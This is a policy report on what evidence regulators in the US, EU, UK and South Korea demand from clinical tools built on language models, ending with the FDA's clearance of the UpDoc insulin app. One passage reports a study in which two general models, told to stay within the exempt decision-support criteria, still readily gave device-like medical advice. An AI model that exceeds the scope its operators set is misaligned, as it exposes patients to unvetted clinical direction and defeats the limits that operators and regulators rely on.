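# What evidence regulators should demand from clinical language model tools before and after approval

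## How device regulators judge software built on language models

A large language model is software that is trained on text and produces text in reply to open-ended input, such as a typed question or a dictated note. Companies build clinical tools on these models. Some tools draft a list of possible diagnoses for a doctor, and others answer patients directly about a new symptom or a missed dose. When a tool has a medical purpose, the law in most countries treats it as a medical device, a legal category that includes pacemakers and thermometers. The manufacturer, which is the company legally responsible for the tool, must then show the regulator that it is safe and works. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some of the evidence comes before sale (premarket evidence) and the rest from the device in use (postmarket evidence).

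Regulators authorise a device for its intended use, rather than approving a model as such. The intended use is what the manufacturer says the tool is for, who should use it and in what setting. Suppose two companies license the same foundation model, a general-purpose model trained by another firm (the model developer). One company sells software that shortens radiology reports for radiologists, and the other sells an app that tells parents whether a feverish child needs a hospital. These are two devices, and each needs its own evidence. The model's score on a medical licensing exam is weak evidence for either device, because a device also includes everything the manufacturer has added to the model, such as its standing instructions, the documents it can look up, the filters on its answers and the screen the user reads.

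Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new content, whether text, images, audio or video. A device counts as generative AI-enabled when such a model is "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to DataGuidance's 2024 regulatory news notice, *USA*.

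### The United States

American law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, most of which companies may sell without review. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most diagnostic software now on sale. Class III covers high-risk products, such as implants that keep patients alive. A device's class largely determines which of three routes to market its manufacturer takes.

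Most devices that need review go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. FDA reviewers first compare the intended uses, and if these differ, the device cannot use this route. They then compare the technology. Differences are acceptable if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A language model tool can fail at either step. An older program that returns a single risk score for sepsis has a much narrower intended use than a tool that discusses a patient's whole record. Free text also raises the new question of whether the device might recommend a drug that does not exist.

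De Novo is the route for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and writes "special controls" for it, which are binding requirements such as a specific performance test or label warning. Later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate, but they must meet the same controls. The first De Novo decision in a category therefore determines much of what later manufacturers must prove.

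Class III devices go through premarket approval. The manufacturer must show that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and cannot rely on an earlier product.

All three routes rest on one legal standard, "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for the intended use, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective when it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Valid evidence ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories. In premarket approval, the manufacturer must show directly that the device meets the standard. In a 510(k), the FDA has already decided that the controls on that type of device give reasonable assurance, and the manufacturer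 shows that its new device belongs to that type. Congress has also told the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer the question, so reviewers cannot demand a test just because it might be informative.

Each of these routes ends in a one-time decision. The American Hospital Association objected to this in comments to the agency, arguing that gaps remain in the monitoring of AI devices once clinicians are using them, according to 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

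### The European Union

The EU has no central agency that authorises devices. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a manufacturer uses a set of rules to assign its product to Class I, IIa, IIb or III. For anything above Class I, it then hires a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has designated. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the technical file and issues a certificate. Manufacturers certify most Class I devices themselves.

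Under the MDR's rule on software, a program whose output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On a plain reading, few language model tools that advise on care can stay in Class I.

The MDR also requires a clinical evaluation. For software, European guidance divides this into three questions: whether there is an accepted link between the output and the patient's condition, whether the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and whether the output helps the intended users with the intended patients. The manufacturer may use published studies, data from an equivalent device or its own trials, and must keep the evaluation up to date after the software goes on sale.

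The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies in addition to the MDR and has been in force since August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, govern their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI becomes high-risk when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR. The product must also need an independent assessment, so in practice the high-risk rules cover software in Class IIa or above.

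There was a long fight in 2026 over whether devices should stay under these duties. Committees of the European Parliament proposed moving device law from Section A to Section B of the annex. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, and EU lawmakers have to write equivalents into the sector's own rules. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, argues for one compliance pathway, with the AI requirements carried out through the device regulations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) answers that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The main question is whether lawmakers would write the equivalent rules, and how soon. The industry has a fair point about duplication, since a notified body already examines risk management and software testing under the MDR. But the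 MDR has no chapter on training data or on human oversight of a model, and a promise to add one later gives no protection in the meantime.

Negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep devices in Section A. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* shows. EU lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards, and the national bodies that would check compliance with them, were not ready. The law also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Commission decisions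 will therefore partly determine how much of the high-risk regime still binds a clinical language model in 2028.

The same law narrows the term "safety component". AI inside a product no longer counts as one if it only assists users, adds convenience or makes service more efficient. A chat function that explains an infusion pump's menus would seem not to count. The change does not affect a stand-alone diagnostic assistant, because the assistant is itself the product.

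The device regulations are also under revision. The Commission proposed a reform in December 2025. According to Trevino's summary of the debate in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would relax classification for certain devices, end the fixed five-year recertification cycle and create a faster path for breakthrough products. A software tool that drops to Class I loses the notified body's review and, with it, high-risk status under the AI Act. The Commission's text would also move device law into Section B, a step that negotiators on the AI Act declined to take in May.

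Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The health ministers of the member states approved their own common position on 8 December 2026, according to the Cypriot news report *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (Sigmalive, 2026). The same day, the German association of testing organisations, TÜV-Verband, welcomed parts of the ministers' text in its statement *Medizinprodukte* but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. Its members earn their living from independent checks, which is a reason for some caution about its warning on checks and less about its warning on AI. The current MDR applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a single text.

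### The United Kingdom and South Korea

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under 2002 regulations based on the EU's older device directives. Much software is still in Class I, where manufacturers self-certify, and the MHRA has said it intends to move more of it into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices that carry the EU's CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Britain has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The MHRA has instead run a scheme called AI Airlock, in which manufacturers and officials work together on the evidence problems of particular AI devices before any rules are written.

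South Korea has gone further towards specific rules. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety sorts devices into four classes, and a separate statute, the Digital Medical Products Act, has covered medical software since January 2025. That same month, the ministry published a guideline on reviewing generative AI devices, more than a year and a half before the FDA released a discussion paper on the subject. A general AI law, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" systems, including medical devices.

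### Four features of language models that strain these systems

All of these regulatory systems developed around products that a manufacturer designs, tests and then sells in a fixed form. AI that reads scans already departed from this pattern somewhat, and FDA staff have been building on their experience with it. In a 2024 executive summary for its advisers, the FDA described its approach to generative AI devices as having much in common with its approach to AI devices generally. Language models depart further from the pattern in four ways.

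The possible inputs to a tool built on a language model are too many to list. A message of 100 tokens (the word fragments in which a model handles text), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^470 forms, though most are gibberish. Large numbers alone do not prevent testing. The possible pixel patterns in a chest X-ray are also too many to count, but a manufacturer can define the population (adults, frontal view, certain machines), test the device on a sample from it and infer how the device will do on the rest. A tool that accepts any question has no such population until people start to use it, and their questions will change as they learn what it can do. The trade publication MedTech Dive also notes that open-ended input and several tasks in one product make it harder to tell where the intended use ends.

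The same input can also yield different answers. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw affects all the later ones, so two runs on the same question can end in different advice. Manufacturers can remove most of this variation by making the software always choose the most likely token. Small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely, and a patient who rewords the question may still get a different answer. If a tool gives dangerous advice on a certain case once in every twenty runs, a tester who tries the case once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The tester would need to run that one case 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

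Many manufacturers rent a foundation model from a developer and access it over the internet. They cannot inspect its training data, so they may be unable to say whether it included their test cases, and they know only the weaknesses the developer chooses to disclose. The developer may have no duties under device law. A later FDA briefing for the same advisers describes products that rely on foundation models which "may not themselves be medical devices". In the EU, the AI Act fills some of this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. This requirement has applied since August 2025, but it covers the model in general and not its performance in a clinic.

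Unlike an ordinary device, a clinical tool that sends its questions to a developer's servers can change without its manufacturer changing it. The developer can replace the model, possibly before the manufacturer notices. Under US rules, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised the change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes and the tests each must pass. Both arrangements depend on the manufacturer knowing that a change is coming. Even when it does know, the evidence it gathered before approval may describe a model that no longer answers patients.

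### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA first took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. On 20 and 21 November 2024 the committee discussed generative AI devices over their whole life, from premarket testing through risk management to monitoring in use. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered digital devices for mental health. Many in the industry expected draft guidance to follow, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). On 18 August 2026 the agency instead released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

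In the document, the FDA groups its questions to the public under a handful of topics. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions. The FDA outlines the topics in a press release issued the same day. The first is risk, which the agency would judge by what the software does and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The second is premarket evaluation through a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and examined. In the first stage of the assessment, benchmarking, the manufacturer tests the finished device on prepared cases, without patients. In the second, clinical confirmation, it tests the device on real patient data, in realistic encounters or in care. The remaining topics are monitoring after release, in proportion to risk; foundation models; and "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own.

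The comparison with physicians is helpful up to a point. Medical schools also cannot examine a student on every patient she will meet, and the profession has long accepted a sample of cases followed by supervised practice. But regulators cannot safely assume, as examiners of doctors can, that a language model that handles hard cases will also handle easy ones, or that the model they tested will be the same one later used in practice.

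The FDA maintains that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whichever model it uses. It asks what contracts or technical controls would let manufacturers detect a developer's update and respond to it. It also suggests a voluntary "foundation model device master file", in which a developer would give the agency information about its model. Manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and that manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary. A developer that earns little from medicine has few reasons to open its records to a regulator, and if the model is not a device, it is doubtful that the FDA could compel it to do so.

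The FDA says the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing legal authority or would need new legislation. It also says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not convey what evidence the agency expects in future applications. Covington's lawyers see no sign that the FDA wants a separate evidentiary standard for generative devices, so "reasonable assurance" would remain the test. They also point out that nothing in the paper connects the two risk axes to Classes I, II and III. A manufacturer can therefore place its product on both axes and still not know which route to market applies. The FDA does ask whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards, which would be a larger departure than anything else in the paper.

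Comments closed on 19 October 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that they were meant to inform future guidance, but gave no date. Going by precedent, that guidance will probably take some time. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years after that. Covington recounts that the FDA meanwhile set policy through individual decisions, authorising the first change control plans in 2020, well before Congress wrote them into law. Manufacturers of language model tools will likewise learn what the FDA wants largely from the devices it authorises.

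## Intended use: which tools must bring evidence, and how much

A manufacturer must give the FDA evidence only if its product is a medical device, which depends on the product's intended use, not its technology. The US statute defines a device as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. The FDA does not regulate a product as a device merely because it includes AI, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

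The FDA applies this definition to each function of a product separately. A hospital's AI assistant might draft letters, look up guidelines and suggest drug doses, and perhaps only the dosing function is a device function. The manufacturer must then provide evidence for that function, and the FDA may also look at how the other functions affect it. If the manufacturer offers the dosing function to pharmacists treating adults, a study of paediatric nurses provides little evidence about that use.

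### The American exemption for decision support

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One kind is clinical decision support, which helps a health professional decide about a patient's care. Exempt software is not a device, so device law requires no application, no testing and no report when the software goes wrong. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Manufacturers usually judge for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, though they can ask the FDA for a ruling.

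Suppose a hospital doctor asks an assistant built on a language model which antibiotic to prescribe for a 70-year-old patient who has pneumonia, takes the blood thinner warfarin and is allergic to penicillin.

**Criterion 1** concerns the input. Software fails if its manufacturer intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern, which the FDA (2026) reads as repeated measurements of a signal. The typed question passes, but an assistant that also interprets the patient's chest X-ray would fail. Numerical results are harder to classify. A single glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA also counts a day's series of troponin tests (a marker of heart damage) as a pattern, yet it accepts a tool that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry. A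 language model connected to the whole medical record will have access to all of these data, so its manufacturer has to decide which to withhold.

**Criterion 2** limits the software to medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A doctor's description of her patient easily meets this criterion. What the model learned in training is harder to justify, because the FDA expects outside information to be independently verified, and nobody can reliably trace a sentence in the model's answer back to a source. The guidance gives the example of a tool that adds a diagnostic recommendation to a radiology report, using information that no one can verify as coming from accepted sources. FDA officials said at an online town hall in March that such a tool fails criterion 2, according to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software,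 Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026). An assistant that retrieves named guidelines and answers from them has a stronger case, although the model may still mix in something from its training.

**Criterion 3** requires the software to give recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement. A list of options passes, even if it is ranked. A specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails, as does any recommendation to a patient or carer. The assistant would pass if it listed three suitable antibiotics with reasons, but fail if it named one drug and a dose. The result may depend on how the doctor words her question, because a language model will probably give a list if she asks for the options and a single drug if she asks for the best one.

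**Criterion 4** requires that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the inputs, the data behind the algorithm, how they developed and validated it, and the results of clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The agency can apply this criterion strictly. In one of its examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the manufacturer does not adequately disclose the inputs, how independent the test data were, or which variables drove the recommendation. In another, a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails because the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match her patient.

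Taken literally, these examples would rule out most assistants built on a rented foundation model, because the manufacturer cannot describe the model's training data. The model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is not a reliable record of how it produced that answer. But an official at the FDA town hall said that a language model function may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The most workable reading is that the doctor checks the advice against a cited source, without needing to follow the model's computation. This could work well for the pneumonia question, since she can read the passage in the guideline. It works less well for a diagnosis based on thirty details in the record, because no single passage supports the diagnosis.

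### What the January 2026 guidance changed

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected one on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

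The largest change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list was a device. Such software still fails criterion 3, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic, one care pathway for chronic low back pain, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". These products are still legally devices, so the FDA could enforce the requirements if it changed its policy.

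This condition suits a narrow tool better than a language model. A company that builds a calculator for one disease can check in advance whether a single answer is appropriate, but the manufacturer of an assistant that accepts any question cannot check each of the thousands of different situations in which it may give one. The antibiotic example only loosely meets the condition, since doctors can often choose between several reasonable drugs.

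The FDA also moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4. This limits the new policy, because enforcement discretion applies only to tools that fail criterion 3 and no other criterion. A tool for urgent decisions does not qualify, because it gives the clinician too little time to review the basis for its advice and so fails criterion 4. The FDA would therefore not regulate a score that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but it would regulate one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm also remains a device. Officials added at the town hall that a 24-hour horizon does not always make a tool time-critical, and that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

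The third subject is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The guidance covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, and it now considers the level of automation under criterion 4. Its remedy is mostly to give clinicians better information. Officials said the agency has no specific recommendations for usability testing to show that clinicians can review the advice independently, though it may request such testing if it doubts that a product meets the criterion.

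The statutory criteria did not change, and software that analyses images or advises patients is still a device. For patient software, the FDA refers manufacturers to its other policies, including a guideline on the clinical evaluation of software. The agency withdrew that guideline on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The guidance reissued on 29 January still lists it, so the FDA is referring manufacturers of patient chatbots to a withdrawn document.

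### Tools that disclaim medical use

A company can also try to stay outside device law by stating that its product has no medical purpose. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using health records that users upload. The company says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students, argues that this statement should not decide whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design and what its maker knows about how customers use it. The paper argues that if OpenAI has not built in guardrails against diagnosis, their absence is part of the design.

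The FDA can look beyond a company's own description of its product, but a missing guardrail is weak evidence of intent, because web search engines don't stop people from diagnosing themselves either. A better argument is that ChatGPT Health interprets a particular person's records, which makes its answers look much more like medical advice. The gap between disclaimers and actual use also extends beyond this product. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on general-purpose models for clinical decisions, despite disclaimers warning against it.

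*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep general models within the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3, neither of which the FDA had authorised as a device, to stay within those criteria, then gave them a range of clinical scenarios. Both models readily produced device-like advice. They are old models now, so the study does not show how often a current product would do the same, but it does show that an instruction to stay within the exemption can fail. A manufacturer that relies on a disclaimer or on the model's standing instructions should therefore have to test the product's actual output, including whether it stays within scope when users push it.

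### Europe's Rule 11

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. Rule 11, the MDR's rule on software, puts a program that informs treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher even if its reader is a doctor who can check the sources. The pneumonia assistant would therefore need a notified body's certificate in the EU, though it might need no evidence at all in the United States. Manufacturers who want to avoid these requirements have reason to argue in the United States that a doctor can review the advice, and in the EU that the software has no medical purpose, for instance because it only stores and retrieves documents.

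The European Commission's proposed reform of the MDR would rewrite Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class, as Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains. A Commission official, quoted by RAPS, said the aim was to match the class to clinical risk and follow the framework of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. That framework is a matrix combining the seriousness of the patient's condition with how much the software's information determines the care.

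Commentators disagree about how much would change. Mondaq's *From Complexity to Clarity* reports that nearly all software is now in Class IIa or above and finds it unclear how far the new wording would alter this. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all of it to stay there. The industry association COCIR argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key terms such as "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. This objection is serious for language models because a chatbot can shift from informing a decision to driving it from one sentence to the next.

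### The FDA's two-axis risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 contains a matrix of its own. One axis shows what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on this axis:

- The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart risk.
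- It gives information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a professional's supervision.
- It takes an action entirely on its own.

The other axis shows how much harm could follow, from limited to severe, if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk rises along both axes, and under the FDA's idea, the amount of evidence would rise with it.

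Advice can rank high on the grid even when the software takes no action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA puts advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high. Tools that act on their own also rank by severity. One that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake in treating the stroke can kill.

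Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right. More independence makes harm more likely because fewer people can catch a mistake, but the grid leaves out how often the software makes mistakes, so an excellent triage tool and a terrible one occupy the same position. That is reasonable for deciding how much evidence to demand, since nobody knows the error rate until the manufacturer has tested the tool. But the grid would be a poor guide to whether a tested product is safe enough to sell.

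The position can also depend on the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, and for a generalist than for a specialist. The FDA is considering placing measurements and laboratory results higher, because users often cannot check them.

Four common kinds of tool show how the grid would work and how it compares with current US law.

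| Tool | What it does | Harm from a wrong output | Current US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note summariser for doctors | Gives information | Usually limited, sometimes severe | Probably not a device |
| Differential diagnosis aid for doctors | Gives information, sometimes directs action | Moderate to severe | Exempt, under enforcement discretion or a device, depending on its design |
| Triage chatbot for patients | Directs action | Severe | A device |
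| Agent that renews prescriptions | Takes action | Depends on the drug | Probably a device if it makes the clinical decision |

If the note summariser leaves out a drug allergy, the result can be a fatal prescription, and a doctor who reads the summary to save time will not see what is missing. Yet the summariser looks like the safest of the four tools, and the FDA lists patient summaries among its examples of exempt software. The exemption mostly doesn't account for this risk, but the grid can, since software that only gives information can still rank high for harm.

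A differential diagnosis aid gives a doctor a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A tool that gives a long list with reasons for each item does little more than inform the doctor. If it ranks one diagnosis far above the rest and suggests the next test, it is directing the doctor's actions. As long as the tool doesn't use images or inform urgent decisions, the first version may avoid FDA review through the exemption, and the second through enforcement discretion.

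The triage chatbot tells patients whether and how soon they need a doctor. The obvious danger is that it sends home someone who is having a heart attack. According to Hall Render, the FDA is also considering the harm from sending too many people to hospital, which leads to unnecessary care, anxiety and a loss of trust. A manufacturer therefore cannot make the tool safe by having it recommend the emergency department in every uncertain case.

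The prescription agent acts under supervision if a doctor approves each renewal. If it renews the drug by itself, as a state scheme in Utah allows, it is at the most autonomous end of the axis. The drug matters as much as the autonomy. Renewing an antihistamine by mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone, but renewing warfarin by mistake for a patient whose blood tests have changed could cause fatal bleeding. A manufacturer could reasonably divide such an agent into several functions by drug and provide evidence for each.

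### Where the grid runs into trouble

The grid works best for software that does one thing, but a single conversation can move from one use to another. A patient might ask what a high potassium result means, then mention that she takes a blood pressure drug, and then ask whether to skip tonight's dose. The first answer gives information and the last directs treatment, even though the product and its label haven't changed. The FDA is considering judging such tools on realistic conversations, as Crowell & Moring report, but it would still have to choose which part of the conversation counts. Using the most directive answer a user could ever obtain would classify nearly every chatbot as action-directing, while using the typical answer would miss the rare ones that hurt people. A better choice would be the most directive answer that ordinary users get with some regularity, which a manufacturer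 can estimate by testing many conversations. Another solution is to limit which decisions depend on the conversation, as in UpDoc, a device cleared in December 2025 that uses a fixed protocol behind its conversational interface.

Hall Render reports that, in the FDA's view, an output can direct action without using words such as "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A manufacturer therefore may not be able to move its product to a safer regulatory position by changing the wording. The FDA's view is sensible, because a patient who reads that her chest pain is probably a pulled muscle, and that she should talk to her doctor if worried, is being told that she can wait. If she is having a heart attack, even the advice to talk to a doctor is dangerous, because she needs an ambulance.

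A larger difficulty is that a tool's position on the grid does not determine its legal treatment. The FDA leaves out the device classes and, as Covington points out, does not say what level of scrutiny it expects in each region of the grid or whether a given function is a device at all. According to Wilson Sonsini, the grid is not meant to settle these matters, but it probably gives some insight into the agency's thinking. It makes sense that the classes do not line up with the grid, because a device's class depends on what controls are needed to give reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Two products with equally severe possible harms can therefore belong to different classes if regulators know how to control one of them better.

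The grid and the decision support exemption also treat risk differently. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that they share concepts, such as whether a user can evaluate the output, but do not match exactly. An app that suggests hydrocortisone to a patient with poison ivy ranks low on the grid but meets the definition of a device because a patient uses it. A tool that recommends one antibiotic to a doctor treating a serious infection ranks much higher but may need no FDA review. The doctor's ability to check the advice is one of several considerations on the grid, while under the exemption it outweighs almost everything except urgency and the type of input.

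### The case for and against the exemption

Supporters of the exemption have a strong argument from ordinary medical practice. Doctors have always used textbooks, journals and colleagues, and no regulator approves a textbook before doctors can use it. Software that finds the right guideline and shows it to a doctor does a similar job. Requiring device review for every drug interaction checker would also drive small companies out of the market and slow updates, leaving some of the remaining tools out of date. Some patients would be harmed because a useful tool was unavailable, and nobody would report those harms.

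The argument is weaker for language models because, unlike textbooks, they write new text for each patient. The exemption also depends on the doctor checking the tool's answer. If checking takes as long as finding the answer herself, the tool saves her no time, so the doctors who gain most from it will tend to be those who check least. The FDA's own discussion of automation bias gives reason to expect this. If the doctor's review fails, device law provides no second safeguard, because it does not require manufacturers of exempt tools to test them before release, retest them when the model changes or report the injuries the tools cause.

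On balance, the exemption makes sense for tools that help a doctor find and read a source, but much less sense for tools whose reasoning the doctor has no practical way to check. The FDA could separate the two by asking manufacturers for evidence that their tools meet criterion 4. A manufacturer could give doctors a set of cases in which some of the tool's recommendations are wrong, allow them the time they would have in a clinic, and count how many errors they catch. This would cost far less than a clinical trial and would test the assumption behind the exemption. Manufacturers can currently claim the exemption without running such a study.

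## What the first authorised devices had to show

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, could not use the decision support exemption because it gives instructions to patients. Its manufacturer, a start-up run by Stanford doctors, had to submit evidence to the FDA, which cleared the app through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. In a press release the following June, UpDoc (2026) called it the first medical software with FDA clearance to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's public summary of the decision shows roughly what the company had to prove, which was less than many people would expect for software that adjusts a drug that can kill in overdose.

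### What the FDA cleared

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a narrow intended use. A clinician prescribes the app and uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets what should happen if glucose is too high or too low. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken by typing, speaking or using a connected meter, and the app replies with the next dose. People with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

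The company chose d-Nav as its predicate, an insulin dose calculator whose users enter their readings on a keypad. The d-Nav app had replaced a handheld device with a built-in glucose meter and kept the same algorithm, according to NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes*. FDA reviewers found that UpDoc and d-Nav had the same intended use. The only difference they list in their comparison table is which insulins each product supports. They add that UpDoc has a PCCP, with five categories of future change (although the text gives the number as six). Voice and chat are missing from the table, although the company calls them a key difference in its summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter.

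The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database classifies UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose", under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators. The review took 85 days. Innolitics, a consultancy, notes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that this regulation lacks the detailed special controls that newer De Novo decisions often create, and that adding a conversational agent did not require UpDoc to take the De Novo route.

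### The evidence in the public record

The FDA's reviewers wrote "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies". The company confirms that it did no clinical testing, but it reports software, cybersecurity and human factors tests, which the FDA discusses under a different heading. The office that reviewed UpDoc mainly handles laboratory tests, so the "Non-Clinical Performance" heading is probably meant for data such as the precision of a blood test's measurements, which a dose calculator does not make.

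In the human factors studies, the company asked intended users to carry out the tasks on which safety depends. The patients were adults with type 2 diabetes who differed in their experience with technology and in how well they managed their condition. Clinicians who set up treatment plans also took part. The FDA concluded that people could use the app without making mistakes that would endanger patients, but it did not publish how many people took part, which tasks they carried out or what mistakes they made.

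The company had to describe the software's requirements, design and security measures, and supply a risk analysis and test results across the expected situations. Because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm, the FDA expected the documentation it requires for software of "major" concern, a category from 2005 guidance.

Neither the FDA nor the company mentions a language model in these documents. A reader cannot find out which model the app uses, how many conversations the company tested, or how often the software recorded a glucose reading incorrectly. The FDA may have seen such figures, since a public summary leaves out most of an application. But other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this decision about what the agency wants from language models.

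### Keeping the model away from the dose

The design explains much of why the FDA asked for so little. UpDoc's cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. Innolitics inferred how they probably work together from UpDoc's patents and the FDA's documents. The Conversation Service turns what the patient says into fixed fields, such as a glucose value, a dose taken, or whether a symptom is present. Other software checks the fields, then the Clinical Service applies the clinician's rules to them, and the Conversation Service passes the result back to the patient.

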